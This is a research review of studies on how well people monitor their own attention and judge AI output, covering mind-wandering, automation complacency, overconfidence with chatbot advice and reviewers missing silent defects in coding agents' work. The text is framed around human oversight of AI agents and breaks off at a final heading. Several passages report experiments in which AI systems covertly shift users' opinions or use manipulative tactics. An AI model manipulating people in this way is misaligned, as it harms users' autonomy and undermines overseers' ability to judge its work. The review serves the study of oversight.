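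Probes that ask about awareness give a better estimate of the share of lapses people notice than the ratio of self-caught to probe-caught lapses does. That ratio depends on how many probes the experimenter uses, because probes sample only a few moments and twice as many would find about twice as many lapses. In *Dissociation of Subjectively Reported and Behaviorally Indexed Mind Wandering*, 14 people doing a vigilance task said they were off task at 33% of probes. On average, they had been unaware of where their attention was in 66% of those cases, so roughly one probe in five found an unnoticed lapse.

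That 66% is uncertain because the sample was small, people differed widely, and participants also said they had been unaware of where their attention was at 22% of the probes that found them on task. *Comparison of trait and state mind wandering* describes other studies as suggesting that healthy people are more often aware of their mind-wandering than not. The share of lapses that go unnoticed could be well under half or as high as two thirds, and it probably depends on the task and the wording of the question. All such figures rely on the assumption that people can report a state they weren't aware of at the time. *Mind-blanking* says earlier research supports this assumption.

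Unnoticed lapses also seem to do more damage than noticed ones. *Lost in the Sauce* (Sayette, Reichle and Schooler, 2009) cites studies in which readers understood less after lapses they reported only when asked than after lapses they caught themselves, and in which people made more errors when they didn't know their minds had wandered.

### More lapses, but no more noticing

Sayette and colleagues used both methods to study the effects of alcohol. They gave 54 men either vodka with cranberry juice or a placebo, and analysed results from 50 of them. The men read *War and Peace* on a computer at their own pace for up to 30 minutes. They pressed a key whenever they caught themselves zoning out, and every two to four minutes they also answered a prompt about whether they were zoning out.

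| | Placebo | Alcohol |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that found the reader zoning out | 12% | 25% |
| Lapses the reader caught, on average | 1.48 | 1.24 |
| Approximate time spent zoning out per lapse caught | 2 minutes | 4.5 minutes |

In the last row, the share of prompts that found a lapse is used as the share of reading time spent zoning out. Men who had drunk alcohol zoned out about twice as much as the placebo group but caught themselves no more often. If they had noticed lapses at the same rate as the placebo group, they would have caught about 3.09 each.

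The gap between 3.09 and 1.24 is less certain than it looks. Sayette and colleagues calculated the expected 3.09 by multiplying the placebo group's 1.48 by 2.09, the ratio of the two groups' probe results. They treated that ratio as exact, although it came from only about seven prompts per man. They also acknowledge that some prompts may have come just before drinkers would have caught themselves. Still, the experiment provides no evidence that people notice more lapses when they have more of them.

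The drinkers rated their intoxication at 35 out of 100 on average, compared with 18 in the placebo group. Like volunteers who know they have missed a night's sleep, they had a general reason to distrust their attention, but this didn't help them catch more of their lapses.

### Supervising reliable automation

Pilots who monitor automated systems do work that resembles overseeing an AI agent, because the system handles most situations correctly and the person has to spot the rare failure. Aviation researchers call poor monitoring of such systems complacency. Prinzel (2002), in *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*, gives the example of a 1987 crash just after take-off from Detroit that killed 154 people. The crew had not used the checklist that would have shown the wing flaps and slats were in the wrong position, and a warning system had also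 failed.

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had forty people complete four 30-minute sessions on a flight simulator. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system detected and handled most malfunctions. The system handled a constant share of malfunctions, either 56% or 88%, for some participants and switched between those levels every ten minutes for others. Participants whose system had constant reliability were much worse at detecting the malfunctions it missed, and this was evident after only 20 minutes.

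Trust seems to play a part. In two studies, Bailey found that people trusted a system more when it was more reliable, and monitored it less well as their trust rose. But trust in a nearly faultless system can't be the whole explanation. According to Prinzel, participants in the 1993 experiment were as bad at monitoring a system that consistently handled 56% of malfunctions as they were at monitoring one that handled 88%. Consistency alone may have been enough to make people stop checking.

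Competing work also affects monitoring. In an earlier air traffic control experiment by Thackray and Touchstone, an automated aid failed twice in two hours. Participants reacted slowly to the first failure but faster to the second, so their monitoring didn't simply get worse. Parasuraman and colleagues thought this was partly because the participants had only one task. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a later review, also gives attention a central role. An overseer who answers email while an agent works may therefore be at greater risk of lapses than one who only watches the agent.

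None of this establishes whether supervisors knew they were missing more. Trust is a judgment about the machine, so someone who trusts an autopilot may know that they have almost stopped watching it, or may believe they are still watching closely. Prinzel ran an experiment on people's confidence in their ability to monitor, which is different from a running estimate of their misses, and found that higher confidence reduced the potential for complacency but had drawbacks, such as limiting how people used automation to manage their workload. Prinzel also reviews earlier experiments that measured detection, reaction times, trust and self-confidence, but mentions no measure of whether supervisors noticed their monitoring getting worse.

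### How closely these tasks resemble reading an AI agent's work

In a typical vigilance experiment, the signal disappears almost at once, the computer sets the pace and a miss has no serious consequences. By contrast, a proposed code change stays on the screen, and the reviewer can reread it, run tests or take a break. Laboratory results may therefore overstate how quickly overseers' attention declines.

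The best evidence on self-paced work comes from breast cancer screening in England. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues analysed the decisions of 360 specialists who examined mammograms from more than a million women and chose their own pace and breaks. They found no significant fall in cancer detection over as many as 200 women in a row. The specialists sped up, from 74 seconds per woman at the start of a session to 55 by the 200th. The share of women they recalled for further tests also fell, from 4.7% to 3.2%, mainly because they raised fewer false alarms.

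A manager who saw only the speed and the recall rate might have thought the specialists were getting careless. The code review logs that Yu and colleagues studied are ambiguous in the same way, because reviewers can also approve more and comment less without becoming less accurate.

The screening data don't rule out a modest decline. The estimated odds of detecting a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998 for every five additional women, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. Over 200 women, this compounds to a fall of about 8%, with an interval from a 21% fall to a 3% rise. A Norwegian study of 610,104 women found that cancer detection fell by about 5% over the first 100 cases, while false alarms fell by more. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think specialists in both countries became less willing to recall women, rather than less able to see signs of cancer.

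Control over the pace may help less when there is too much work. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a study of 22 airport baggage screeners who set their own pace. The screeners showed little sign of a decline at low or medium workloads, but they did decline when the workload was high. An overseer with a long queue of short commands to approve is probably closer to those busy screeners, and to the students watching for zeros, than a developer who spends an hour on one code change. Mammogram specialists also have unusual expertise, since each must read at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year, and they look for signs of one disease, while an AI agent's mistakes can take many forms.

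Letting people set their own pace doesn't keep their minds on a task either. The men reading *War and Peace* could slow down or turn back a page, but even the placebo group zoned out 12% of the time, as measured by prompts. An overseer can reread a passage they skimmed, but only if they realise they weren't taking it in.

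## Experiments on confidence when people answer with AI help

A confident answer from an AI system may convince an overseer that they don't need to look again. Psychologists have begun to study this by having people answer questions with a chatbot's help and asking how sure they are of their answers. This task is simpler than reviewing an agent's code, but it lets researchers precisely compare how often people were right with how often they thought they were.

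### Law-school problems with ChatGPT

In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025) gave 246 people in the United States 20 logical reasoning problems from the law school admission test. ChatGPT (GPT-4o) was available beside each problem, and participants had to send it at least one message before answering. They rated their confidence after every answer and estimated their total score at the end.

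Participants who used ChatGPT got 13.0 problems right on average but thought they had got 16.5 right, an overestimate of about 3.5. In an earlier study by Jansen and colleagues, 3,543 people solved the same problems without AI and averaged 9.5. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7, so participants would have done slightly better by copying all its answers.

Comparing these people with Jansen's sample is risky, because the two groups may have differed in other ways. In a second study, Fernandes and colleagues therefore recruited their own control group. They also promised participants a small bonus for estimating their scores accurately.

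| | With ChatGPT (245 people) | Without AI (207 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems right, out of 20 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Problems they thought they got right | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Average confidence in right answers | 86 | 78 |
| Average confidence in wrong answers | 83 | 73 |
| Metacognitive sensitivity | 0.62 | 0.61 |

The sensitivity figure is the chance that a person rated their confidence higher on a randomly chosen right answer than on a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Both groups scored only slightly above 0.5.

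In the second study, ChatGPT users were more confident than the control group but also more accurate, and the two groups overestimated themselves by almost the same amount. This gives little reason to think that AI help made people worse at judging their own performance. Sensitivity normally rises with accuracy, yet the ChatGPT users were no more sensitive than the control group, which could mean that they made poorer use of the evidence they had. But much of their extra accuracy came from ChatGPT's reasoning rather than their own, so the usual relationship may not apply.

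### Optimism, noise and AI literacy

Fernandes and colleagues also fitted a model that separates two sources of error in self-estimates, general optimism and vagueness. In the model, a person with skill θ gets a share Φ(θ) of the problems right, where Φ turns a distance on the normal curve into a proportion. The share they believe they got right is

Φ((θ + b) / σ),

where b is optimism and σ is the noise in people's knowledge of their own skill. When σ is 1, estimates rise in step with skill. A larger σ pulls everyone's estimate toward the middle, which produces the Dunning–Kruger pattern.

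Fitting the model to Jansen's sample gave a b of 0.23 and a σ of 1.78. With those values, someone who gets 30% of problems right would guess 43%, and someone who gets 80% right would guess 73%. For the ChatGPT users in the first study, b was 0.45 and σ was 1.01, so people with the same two scores would guess 47% and 90%. The ChatGPT users' guesses are both too high, but they are almost as far apart as the real scores.

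In the second study, the groups no longer differed clearly in optimism (0.63 with ChatGPT and 0.75 without). Noise was still lower with ChatGPT (1.13) than without (1.53).

Fernandes and colleagues conclude that AI use eliminated the Dunning–Kruger effect, but that is true only of the noise in their model. In the first study's raw scores, the 110 lowest scorers overestimated themselves by 4.5 problems and the 22 highest by 1.7. ChatGPT also made people's scores so similar that the model had few differences in skill to analyze. If all 20 problems were equally hard, luck alone would account for about three quarters of the variation in ChatGPT users' scores in the second study, and about two fifths of the variation without AI.

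The researchers also asked ChatGPT users to rate their own AI literacy. Those who claimed more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores more, with correlations of 0.21 and 0.20 in the two studies. Co-author Robin Welsch suggests in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that AI literacy may be too technical to help people work well with AI.

The correlations might arise because some people rate themselves generously on everything, including their knowledge of AI and their test scores. They are also weak, each accounting for only about 4% of the variation in overestimation. People's ratings of their practical skill with AI had no clear relationship with overestimation in either study. So technical knowledge probably doesn't protect people from overestimating themselves, but it's too early to say that it makes them overestimate themselves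 more.

### When the AI is secretly wrong half the time

In ordinary use, people can't easily tell how much of a wrong answer is the chatbot's fault. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, controlled this by secretly deciding when the chatbot would be wrong. They ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using seven questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

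Participants with AI access could consult GPT-4o or ignore it. On each question, hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation.

In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without AI got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with AI access got 71.0% right when the AI was accurate and 31.5% when it was faulty. People with access consulted the AI on just over half the questions. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they gave its answer about 80% of the time.

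At the end, people with AI access rated their overall confidence at 77%, compared with 65% for those without. Because the AI was wrong about half the time, people with access answered about 51% of all questions correctly, only five points more than the group without AI. If the ratings are read as probabilities, both groups were overconfident, by about 26 points with AI and 20 without.

Participants' confidence also fell little, if at all, when the AI misled them more often. Replacing one accurate AI answer with a faulty one would lower a participant's expected score by nearly six percentage points, but average confidence fell by only about one point for each extra faulty answer, and that drop could be due to chance.

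Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. But their experiments measured whether people gave the AI's answer, not how hard they thought about it. When the AI was wrong, it always gave the answer that tempts people even without AI, and people without AI got more than half the questions wrong. Some of those who gave the AI's wrong answer may have thought the question through and made the same mistake.

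The second experiment tested time pressure. A 30-second limit reduced accuracy on a question answered without AI from 47% to 33%. Among people who used the AI at least twice, accuracy fell from 80% to 71% when the AI was right and from 20% to 12% when it was wrong, so the gap between the two cases stayed at about 59 points. People under the time limit didn't consult the AI more often.

In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right.

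| | No money or feedback | Money and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without AI (one question each) | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Rejected faulty advice after consulting the AI | 20.0% | 42.3% |

Money and feedback more than doubled the rate at which people rejected faulty advice, but they also improved people's unaided answers. So people still did worse with a faulty AI than on their own, by 19 points with money and feedback and 12 points without. The unaided figures come from one question per person, so the increase from 12 to 19 may not be real. The experiment also can't separate the effects of money and feedback.

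This time, participants rated their confidence after every answer. It averaged 82% with AI available and 77.5% on the question without it. Participants were about equally confident whether the AI was right or wrong, although their accuracy differed by 37 points. Still, each extra ten points of confidence went with 22% higher odds of being right. Money and feedback didn't clearly change their confidence.

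### Fewer people say "I don't know"

In those experiments, participants had no clear way to decline a question. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), they could leave a question blank or say they didn't know. Across five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a football team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

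In experiments 1a, 1b, 2 and 3, people with AI access chose whether to see the model's advice. In experiment 4, the advice appeared automatically. When money was at stake, a right answer earned ten cents, a wrong one cost ten cents, and "I don't know" cost nothing.

| Experiment | People | Money at stake | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
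|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 310 | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 812 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | 843 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | 853 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People answered more questions with AI but got fewer right, so some must have given up answers they would have got right alone. Only experiment 2 measured confidence. When no money was at stake, the group without AI had an average confidence of 29.6 out of 100, close to its accuracy of 28%. The group with AI had an average confidence of 75.9 and an accuracy of 10%.

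Putting money at stake made people more careful with the AI. They asked for its advice on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4 in experiment 2, and on 4.5 instead of 5.3 in experiment 3. They also got more answers right. In experiments 3 and 4, people with AI said "I don't know" a little more often when money was at stake, though still far less often than people without AI. But in experiment 2, money barely affected the confidence of people with AI, which was 73.5 with stakes.

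At the average rates in experiment 2, someone with AI advice would have lost about 38 cents over the six questions, compared with about 8 cents for someone without it.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that having an answer available lowers people's confidence threshold for responding, but their results don't require a lower threshold. The simpler explanation is that the advice made people much too sure. Under the payment rule, answering pays whenever a person has a better than even chance of being right, so people who are 74% sure should answer even if their threshold hasn't moved.

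### Misplaced trust or poor self-monitoring?

These participants may have misjudged the AI rather than themselves. If an assistant has usually been right, it is reasonable to be fairly sure of its next answer. If an experimenter then secretly makes the assistant fail, a sensible person will look overconfident. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to AI is not inherently irrational.

The objection applies most clearly to the film questions. Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately used bad advice to rule out sensible reliance on a good tool as an explanation for the results. But the participants didn't know the advice was bad or which model had produced it. The stronger models the researchers tried, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were often right on all but the hardest questions, so being about 75% sure of advice from one of those models might have been reasonable. The researchers acknowledge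 that they haven't tested what happens when the advice is usually correct.

Fernandes and colleagues used ordinary ChatGPT, and their results suggest that people overrated it. Before seeing the problems, participants in the first study expected to get 16.0 right with ChatGPT's help. Afterwards they estimated 16.5, so doing the task hardly changed their view. They also thought ChatGPT alone would get 17.7, four more than it did. Their estimate of how many they could solve without AI was 11.6 both before and after, so using ChatGPT apparently didn't make them think they were better reasoners.

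If participants had used a newer model that got 17 problems right, their estimates could have been accurate even if they were no better at judging themselves. Accurate estimates made with a reliable AI therefore don't prove that people are monitoring their own work.

Misplaced trust is only part of the explanation. People may also fail to look for evidence that the AI is wrong, rather than misread the evidence they have. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people could often have found the AI's mistake with a little arithmetic. Even with money and feedback, they got 46% of questions right when the AI was wrong, compared with 64% without AI. Some must have accepted a wrong answer to a question they could have solved, and they might have doubted that answer if they had checked it.

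Feedback should correct misplaced trust, and people who received it did reject more faulty advice. But each person could consult the AI on only six questions, and its advice was faulty on about half of them. Someone who consulted it half the time would have seen one or two faulty answers, which is little to learn from. A clearer test would tell people the AI's true error rate and see whether their confidence then matched their accuracy, but none of the three teams did this.

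On balance, the objection is right that these experiments don't establish that AI damages self-monitoring. But the objection is less reassuring about oversight, because an overseer's job is to catch the errors of a system that is usually right. If overseers base their confidence on the system's reputation, they have no reason to become less confident when their own checking gets worse.

### Comparing people with their earlier selves

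The table shows which experiments measured the same people more than once.

| Study | Comparison | What people judged |
|---|---|---|
| Fernandes and colleagues | Different people with and without AI | Confidence in each answer and total score |
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | Different people with and without AI | Overall confidence |
| Shaw and Nave, third experiment | The same people with AI and on one question without it | Confidence in each answer |
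| Marcoccia and colleagues | Different people with and without AI | Confidence in each answer, in experiment 2 |
| Glickman and Sharot | The same people before and during contact with an algorithm | How much the algorithm influenced them |

In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, the same people were more confident when AI was available than when it wasn't. But the question without AI came at a random point, so the comparison measures the effect of having AI, not a change in confidence over time.

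Glickman and Sharot come closest, because they measured people's judgment before the AI could affect it. In one experiment, participants saw 12 faces at a time and decided whether the average expression was more happy or more sad. Half the sets were more sad, and participants at first called 49.9% of all the sets sad. They then worked with an AI system biased toward "sad", and by the last block they were calling 61% of the sets sad. They gave these answers before seeing the AI's response to the same faces, so they weren't copying it.

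Another experiment tested whether people knew how much an algorithm had affected them. After a baseline block, 120 participants worked with three algorithms to estimate what percentage of moving dots were going right. One algorithm was always accurate, one overstated the percentage by about 25 points on average, and one made random errors in both directions. Again, participants gave their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's.

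Working with the biased algorithm shifted people's own estimates to the right, from 0.6 points too high to 2.7 points too high. Working with the accurate one reduced their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. Relative to how much people vary, the biased algorithm changed them about as much as the accurate one did. But participants said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, and they rated the biased algorithm's influence about the same as the random one's.

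Underestimating the biased algorithm's influence isn't quite the same as failing to notice a decline in judgment. With the biased algorithm, the direction of participants' errors changed, but their average error was 14.7 points, slightly lower than at baseline, perhaps because practice made up for the bias. Also, Glickman and Sharot's question was about influence, and someone could underestimate an algorithm's influence while correctly judging their own accuracy.

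### Noticing influence and resisting it

Later studies have looked for the same lack of awareness when AI affects people's opinions and choices. In two experiments described in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) had 2,582 people write about social issues while an AI system suggested completions that favoured one side. The topics included the death penalty and whether felons should be allowed to vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. In a survey afterwards, participants' attitudes had moved toward the AI's position, and most were unaware of it.

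People can also be sceptical of an AI system and still underestimate its effect on them. *First Impressions* (2026) compared how much AI summaries influenced participants with how much participants thought the summaries did. The summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked them as such. They often swayed people who had marked them as unhelpful. Telling such people to trust AI less might achieve little, because they already believe they don't trust it much.

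Awareness of manipulation is hard to measure. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) compared two manipulative AI agents with a neutral one. In financial decisions, 87% and 79% of participants found the manipulative agents helpful, compared with 98% for the neutral agent. Only 13% and 29% mentioned signs of a hidden motive, but participants weren't asked about this, so others may have had suspicions they didn't mention. Nobody mentioned such signs with the neutral agent, which suggests that those who did with the manipulative agents were responding to something real.

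Some people notice when an AI system influences their judgment, but noticing doesn't always help them resist it. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an AI system adapted its arguments to personal information about each participant. Participants found it easier to detect when the system used their circumstances than when it adapted its style. They acknowledged that the arguments had influenced them, yet their rankings of the options still changed. An overseer who knows that an AI system affects their judgment may also be unable to correct for it, especially if they don't know how large the effect is.

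Warnings have not reliably reduced AI's influence on people. In Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, Williams-Ceci says neither warning participants beforehand nor debriefing them afterwards reduced the shift in their attitudes. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on a chatbot that always took the user's side in a personal conflict. The labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how much it swayed them.

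By contrast, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning helped people resist persuasion by AI. Participants stated their beliefs before and after a conversation in which an AI system tried to change their minds. The result is compatible with the finding about AI literacy from Fernandes and colleagues, who studied how technical knowledge relates to people's estimates of their own scores, rather than how a warning about upcoming persuasion affects their resistance to it.

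People can also become harder to manipulate without becoming more aware of the manipulation. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested ways of protecting people from manipulative tactics in AI conversations. A warning at the moment of manipulation made people less likely to comply, but no more likely to report the tactic or to say afterwards that they had noticed it. Across all participants, those who trusted AI more complied more often (correlation 0.22) and reported less awareness (−0.33). The researchers measured trust only after the conversation, so the conversation may have affected it.

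## Experiments on checking an AI agent's work

An overseer usually sees an agent's work only after it is finished, and then has to decide whether to accept it. In a few recent experiments, researchers recreated this situation using work whose errors they already knew, and asked participants how sure they were of their verdicts. The study by Dissanayake and colleagues is the most detailed.

The researchers' 12 interviews with regular AI users shaped the experiment that followed. Several interviewees judged an agent's work only by whether the result seemed to work, and one rarely looked further "unless it is not working". Some kept prompting and approving without thinking about the content, so they could be busy without checking anything. The researchers therefore wanted errors that would still let a program appear to work.

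Thirty-six programmers, mostly of intermediate skill, each used a coding agent to complete six short Python tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, code with a silent defect for another and visibly failing code for a third, in varying order. The visibly failing code came with a comment exposing the problem. Participants had to pass automated checks before handing off their code, and the instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality. Code with silent defects passed them.

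After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the final code met every requirement (a form of oversight confidence) and how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions (perceived thoroughness).

### The missing refund

One task called for a function that totals each member's charges, subtracting refunds and leaving out cancelled charges. The silent defect in the agent's code was that it ignored refunds. If a member paid $50 and got a full refund, the code would return $50 instead of zero.

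Running the supplied example again would not necessarily expose this defect. Testing a cancelled charge would be a more thoughtful check, but it would also give the correct result because the code handled cancellations properly. To find the defect, a participant had to test a charge together with a refund or notice the mistake while reading the code. Nine of the 12 people who received it fixed it.

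In another, much harder task, the code had to merge overlapping class times in the same room. The agent had written "less than or equal to" instead of "less than", so the code also merged a class ending at 10:00 with one starting at 10:00. Only one of 12 people fixed the error, yet average confidence on the task was 4.08 out of 5.

Across all six tasks, participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The other 43 stayed in the final code and so count as missed, even if the participant had noticed something. The table shows how far participants' checking got in those 43 cases.

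| How far the checking got | Missed defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Added general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

In 37 of the 43 cases, participants did more than the study required, so they could honestly say they had checked. One explained that when their tests and the automated checks passed, "I assumed the solution was correct". According to research cited by Mitchell and colleagues, experienced developers take the same shortcut. Other participants asked the agent to handle unusual cases or write the tests, so they depended on the agent to think of what might be wrong.

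### Confidence and perceived thoroughness

Participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where they missed a silent defect. Their confidence averaged about 4.05 when they missed a defect and 4.25 when they fixed one. The study is too small to rule out a weak link between confidence and success, but these ratings would have given a manager little help in deciding which code needed a second look.

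Confidence may stay flat partly because finding a flaw makes people wonder what else is wrong. In Shakiba and Chaffey's *Beyond Correctness* (2026), 145 first-year software engineering students recorded 962 exchanges with AI tools. The same student tended to be less confident in their evaluation when they thought an output had minor flaws than when they thought it was perfect. The researchers didn't compare confidence with whether the students' evaluations were right. Still, if noticing a flaw lowers confidence, people who catch errors may feel no surer of the final result than those who see nothing wrong.

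Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were a better guide to whether they had fixed a defect. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, these ratings averaged 4.14 for silent defects that participants fixed and 3.49 for those they missed. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on average for the one they fixed. Ten gave the fixed defect a higher rating, four rated both the same and one gave the fixed defect a lower rating. The published breakdown omits the sixteenth person, but even if that person also gave the fixed defect a lower rating, the count would be ten against two.

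These ratings were informative when the researchers compared each person's ratings with their own other ratings, because people use rating scales differently. Suppose Ana rates her thoroughness at 5 after checking for ten minutes and 4 after checking for five. Ben, who is harder on himself, gives 3 and 2. Both lower their rating by a point when they check less. But Ana's rating for a quick check is higher than Ben's for a careful one, so comparing the two would wrongly suggest that her quick check was more thorough.

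Participants tended to give higher thoroughness ratings when they spent longer on a task than was usual for them (correlation 0.26) or ran the code more often than usual (0.16). Even the stronger correlation is modest, with time accounting for only about 7% of the variation in each person's ratings. People who generally gave high ratings had not clearly checked more than people who gave low ones.

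Participants also rated their thoroughness at the end of the task, so finding a defect may have raised their rating by giving them good evidence that they had checked well. An overseer would need the rating mainly after finding nothing, to judge whether they had looked hard enough. Comparing fixed defects with missed ones doesn't show whether a low rating would help in that situation.

For each of the 16 people, the two defects also came from different tasks. Success rates on those tasks ranged from 8% to 75%, so some may have required more work. Participants also succeeded more often in the second round, when they may have been trying harder on everything. The 0.93-point difference is promising evidence that people can tell when they have checked less than usual, but it comes from a small group and has several possible causes.

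The share of their silent defects that participants fixed also rose with skill, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced programmers, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident. Frequent use of AI agents made no detectable difference to how many defects people fixed.

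### Feedback and a fading warning

Between rounds, participants saw the results for their first three solutions. They fixed 27.8% of silent defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second. They made extra checks on about nine tasks in ten in both rounds, but the checks seem to have improved. Participants recognised 31% of the defects in the first round and 54% in the second.

Average confidence on these tasks hardly changed, going from 4.17 to 4.09, even though the same people's performance had shifted by more than 20 percentage points. Disappointing results should have lowered their confidence, but more careful checking should have raised it, so the two effects could have cancelled out. One participant, who had been sure of all three solutions and learned that one had failed, suspected "a trap" and checked more carefully afterwards. That person had learned something about their own judgment,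 whatever confidence rating they then gave.

The change was also an improvement, not a decline. And since everyone received feedback, the experiment can't separate its effect from that of practice.

A visible failure may have made participants more careful for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when the agent had done one task correctly in between. That would fit the complacency that aviation researchers found with reliable automation.

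However, those 11 cases came from only six people. The published counts also seem to be missing one fixed defect, since they add up to 13 (12 and 1) but the overall success rate after a visible failure implies 14. If the missing one belongs to the smaller group, that group's success rate doubles to 18%. Participants did about equally well whether the silent defect came before or after the visible failure in the same round (39% and 40%), but this comparison is also imperfect, because everyone had already seen a visible failure by the second round. The fading effect is plausible, but a larger experiment is needed to test it.

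### Confidence in other reviewing experiments

Other researchers found the same flat confidence in a simpler task. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026), 86 programmers, two thirds of them professionals, judged assertions written by a large language model (LLM). An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result. Each programmer saw ten assertions, half of them wrong.

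The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the wrong ones. Nine in ten thought one wrong assertion, about a function that finds the elements two lists have in common, was correct. Average confidence stayed between 3.98 and 4.14 on a scale from 0 to 5, regardless of whether the assertion was correct or whether the programmer judged it correctly.

Participants rejected 49% of wrong assertions and 26% of correct ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.6. Discrimination that weak limits metacognitive sensitivity, so it isn't surprising that their confidence didn't distinguish correct verdicts from incorrect ones. It is more worrying that they rated their confidence at around 4 out of 5 when they were right about six times in ten, although the scale didn't ask for a probability.

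Incomplete explanations could make programmers more confident without making them more accurate. Some assertions came with a comment in plain English, and some of these comments left out a condition that the assertion tested. Programmers were right 54% of the time with an incomplete comment and 63% of the time with no comment, yet they rated their confidence higher with the incomplete comment (4.25 versus 3.99). The difference in accuracy may be due to chance, but the difference in confidence probably isn't.

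*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar with an agent that operates a web browser. Twelve employees of a large technology firm each judged eight of the agent's answers, half of them wrong. They checked four answers using the agent's ordinary step-by-step record and four using a new interface that also listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. The interface put a green tick next to each requirement the agent had marked as met, even if the agent was wrong.

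People found errors faster with the new interface, taking 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But the published averages imply that they missed 11 of 24 wrong answers with each interface. Their average confidence in these mistaken approvals was higher with the new interface, at 4.82 out of 7 compared with 3.64 with the ordinary record.

With the ordinary record, people were also much less sure when they approved a wrong answer (3.64) than when they approved a right one (5.05), so their hesitation was a useful warning. With the new interface, the averages were 4.82 and 4.71, and lower confidence no longer signalled a mistake. The sample is tiny, and the true rise in confidence when approving wrong answers could be anywhere from almost nothing to very large. Still, the result suggests that how the system presents its work partly determines whether reviewers' confidence is informative. A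 tidy list of ticks may remove the unease that would have made someone look again.

The table compares people's confidence when they caught an error with their confidence when they missed one. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, "caught" means the participant fixed the error.

| Study | Errors caught | Confidence when caught | Confidence when missed | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 39% | 4.25 | 4.05 | 1–5 |
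| Kaufman and colleagues | 49% | about 4 | about 4 | 0–5 |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, ordinary record | 54% | 3.54 | 3.64 | 1–7 |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, new interface | 54% | 4.23 | 4.82 | 1–7 |

People's remarks while they work may be no more reliable. In *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025) gave 12 database questions to 20 people who knew SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The ten who had an AI system write the queries got 46% of the answers right, while the ten who wrote their own got 64% right, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the wrong answers came from queries that ran and returned a plausible table. Positive remarks during a task didn't reliably predict a correct answer, though usable recordings existed for only four people in the AI group.

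People's confidence in their checking may come from general beliefs about themselves and the tool rather than from the checking itself. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) reports a survey with about 460 responses from researchers who program with AI. Their confidence in evaluating AI code was unrelated to how many checking methods they reported using (correlation 0.05). It was moderately correlated with their confidence in doing the task alone (0.30) and in the AI tool (0.33). But the survey compared different people, so it could easily have missed a link between confidence and checking within one person.

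### Cases where people's doubts were useful

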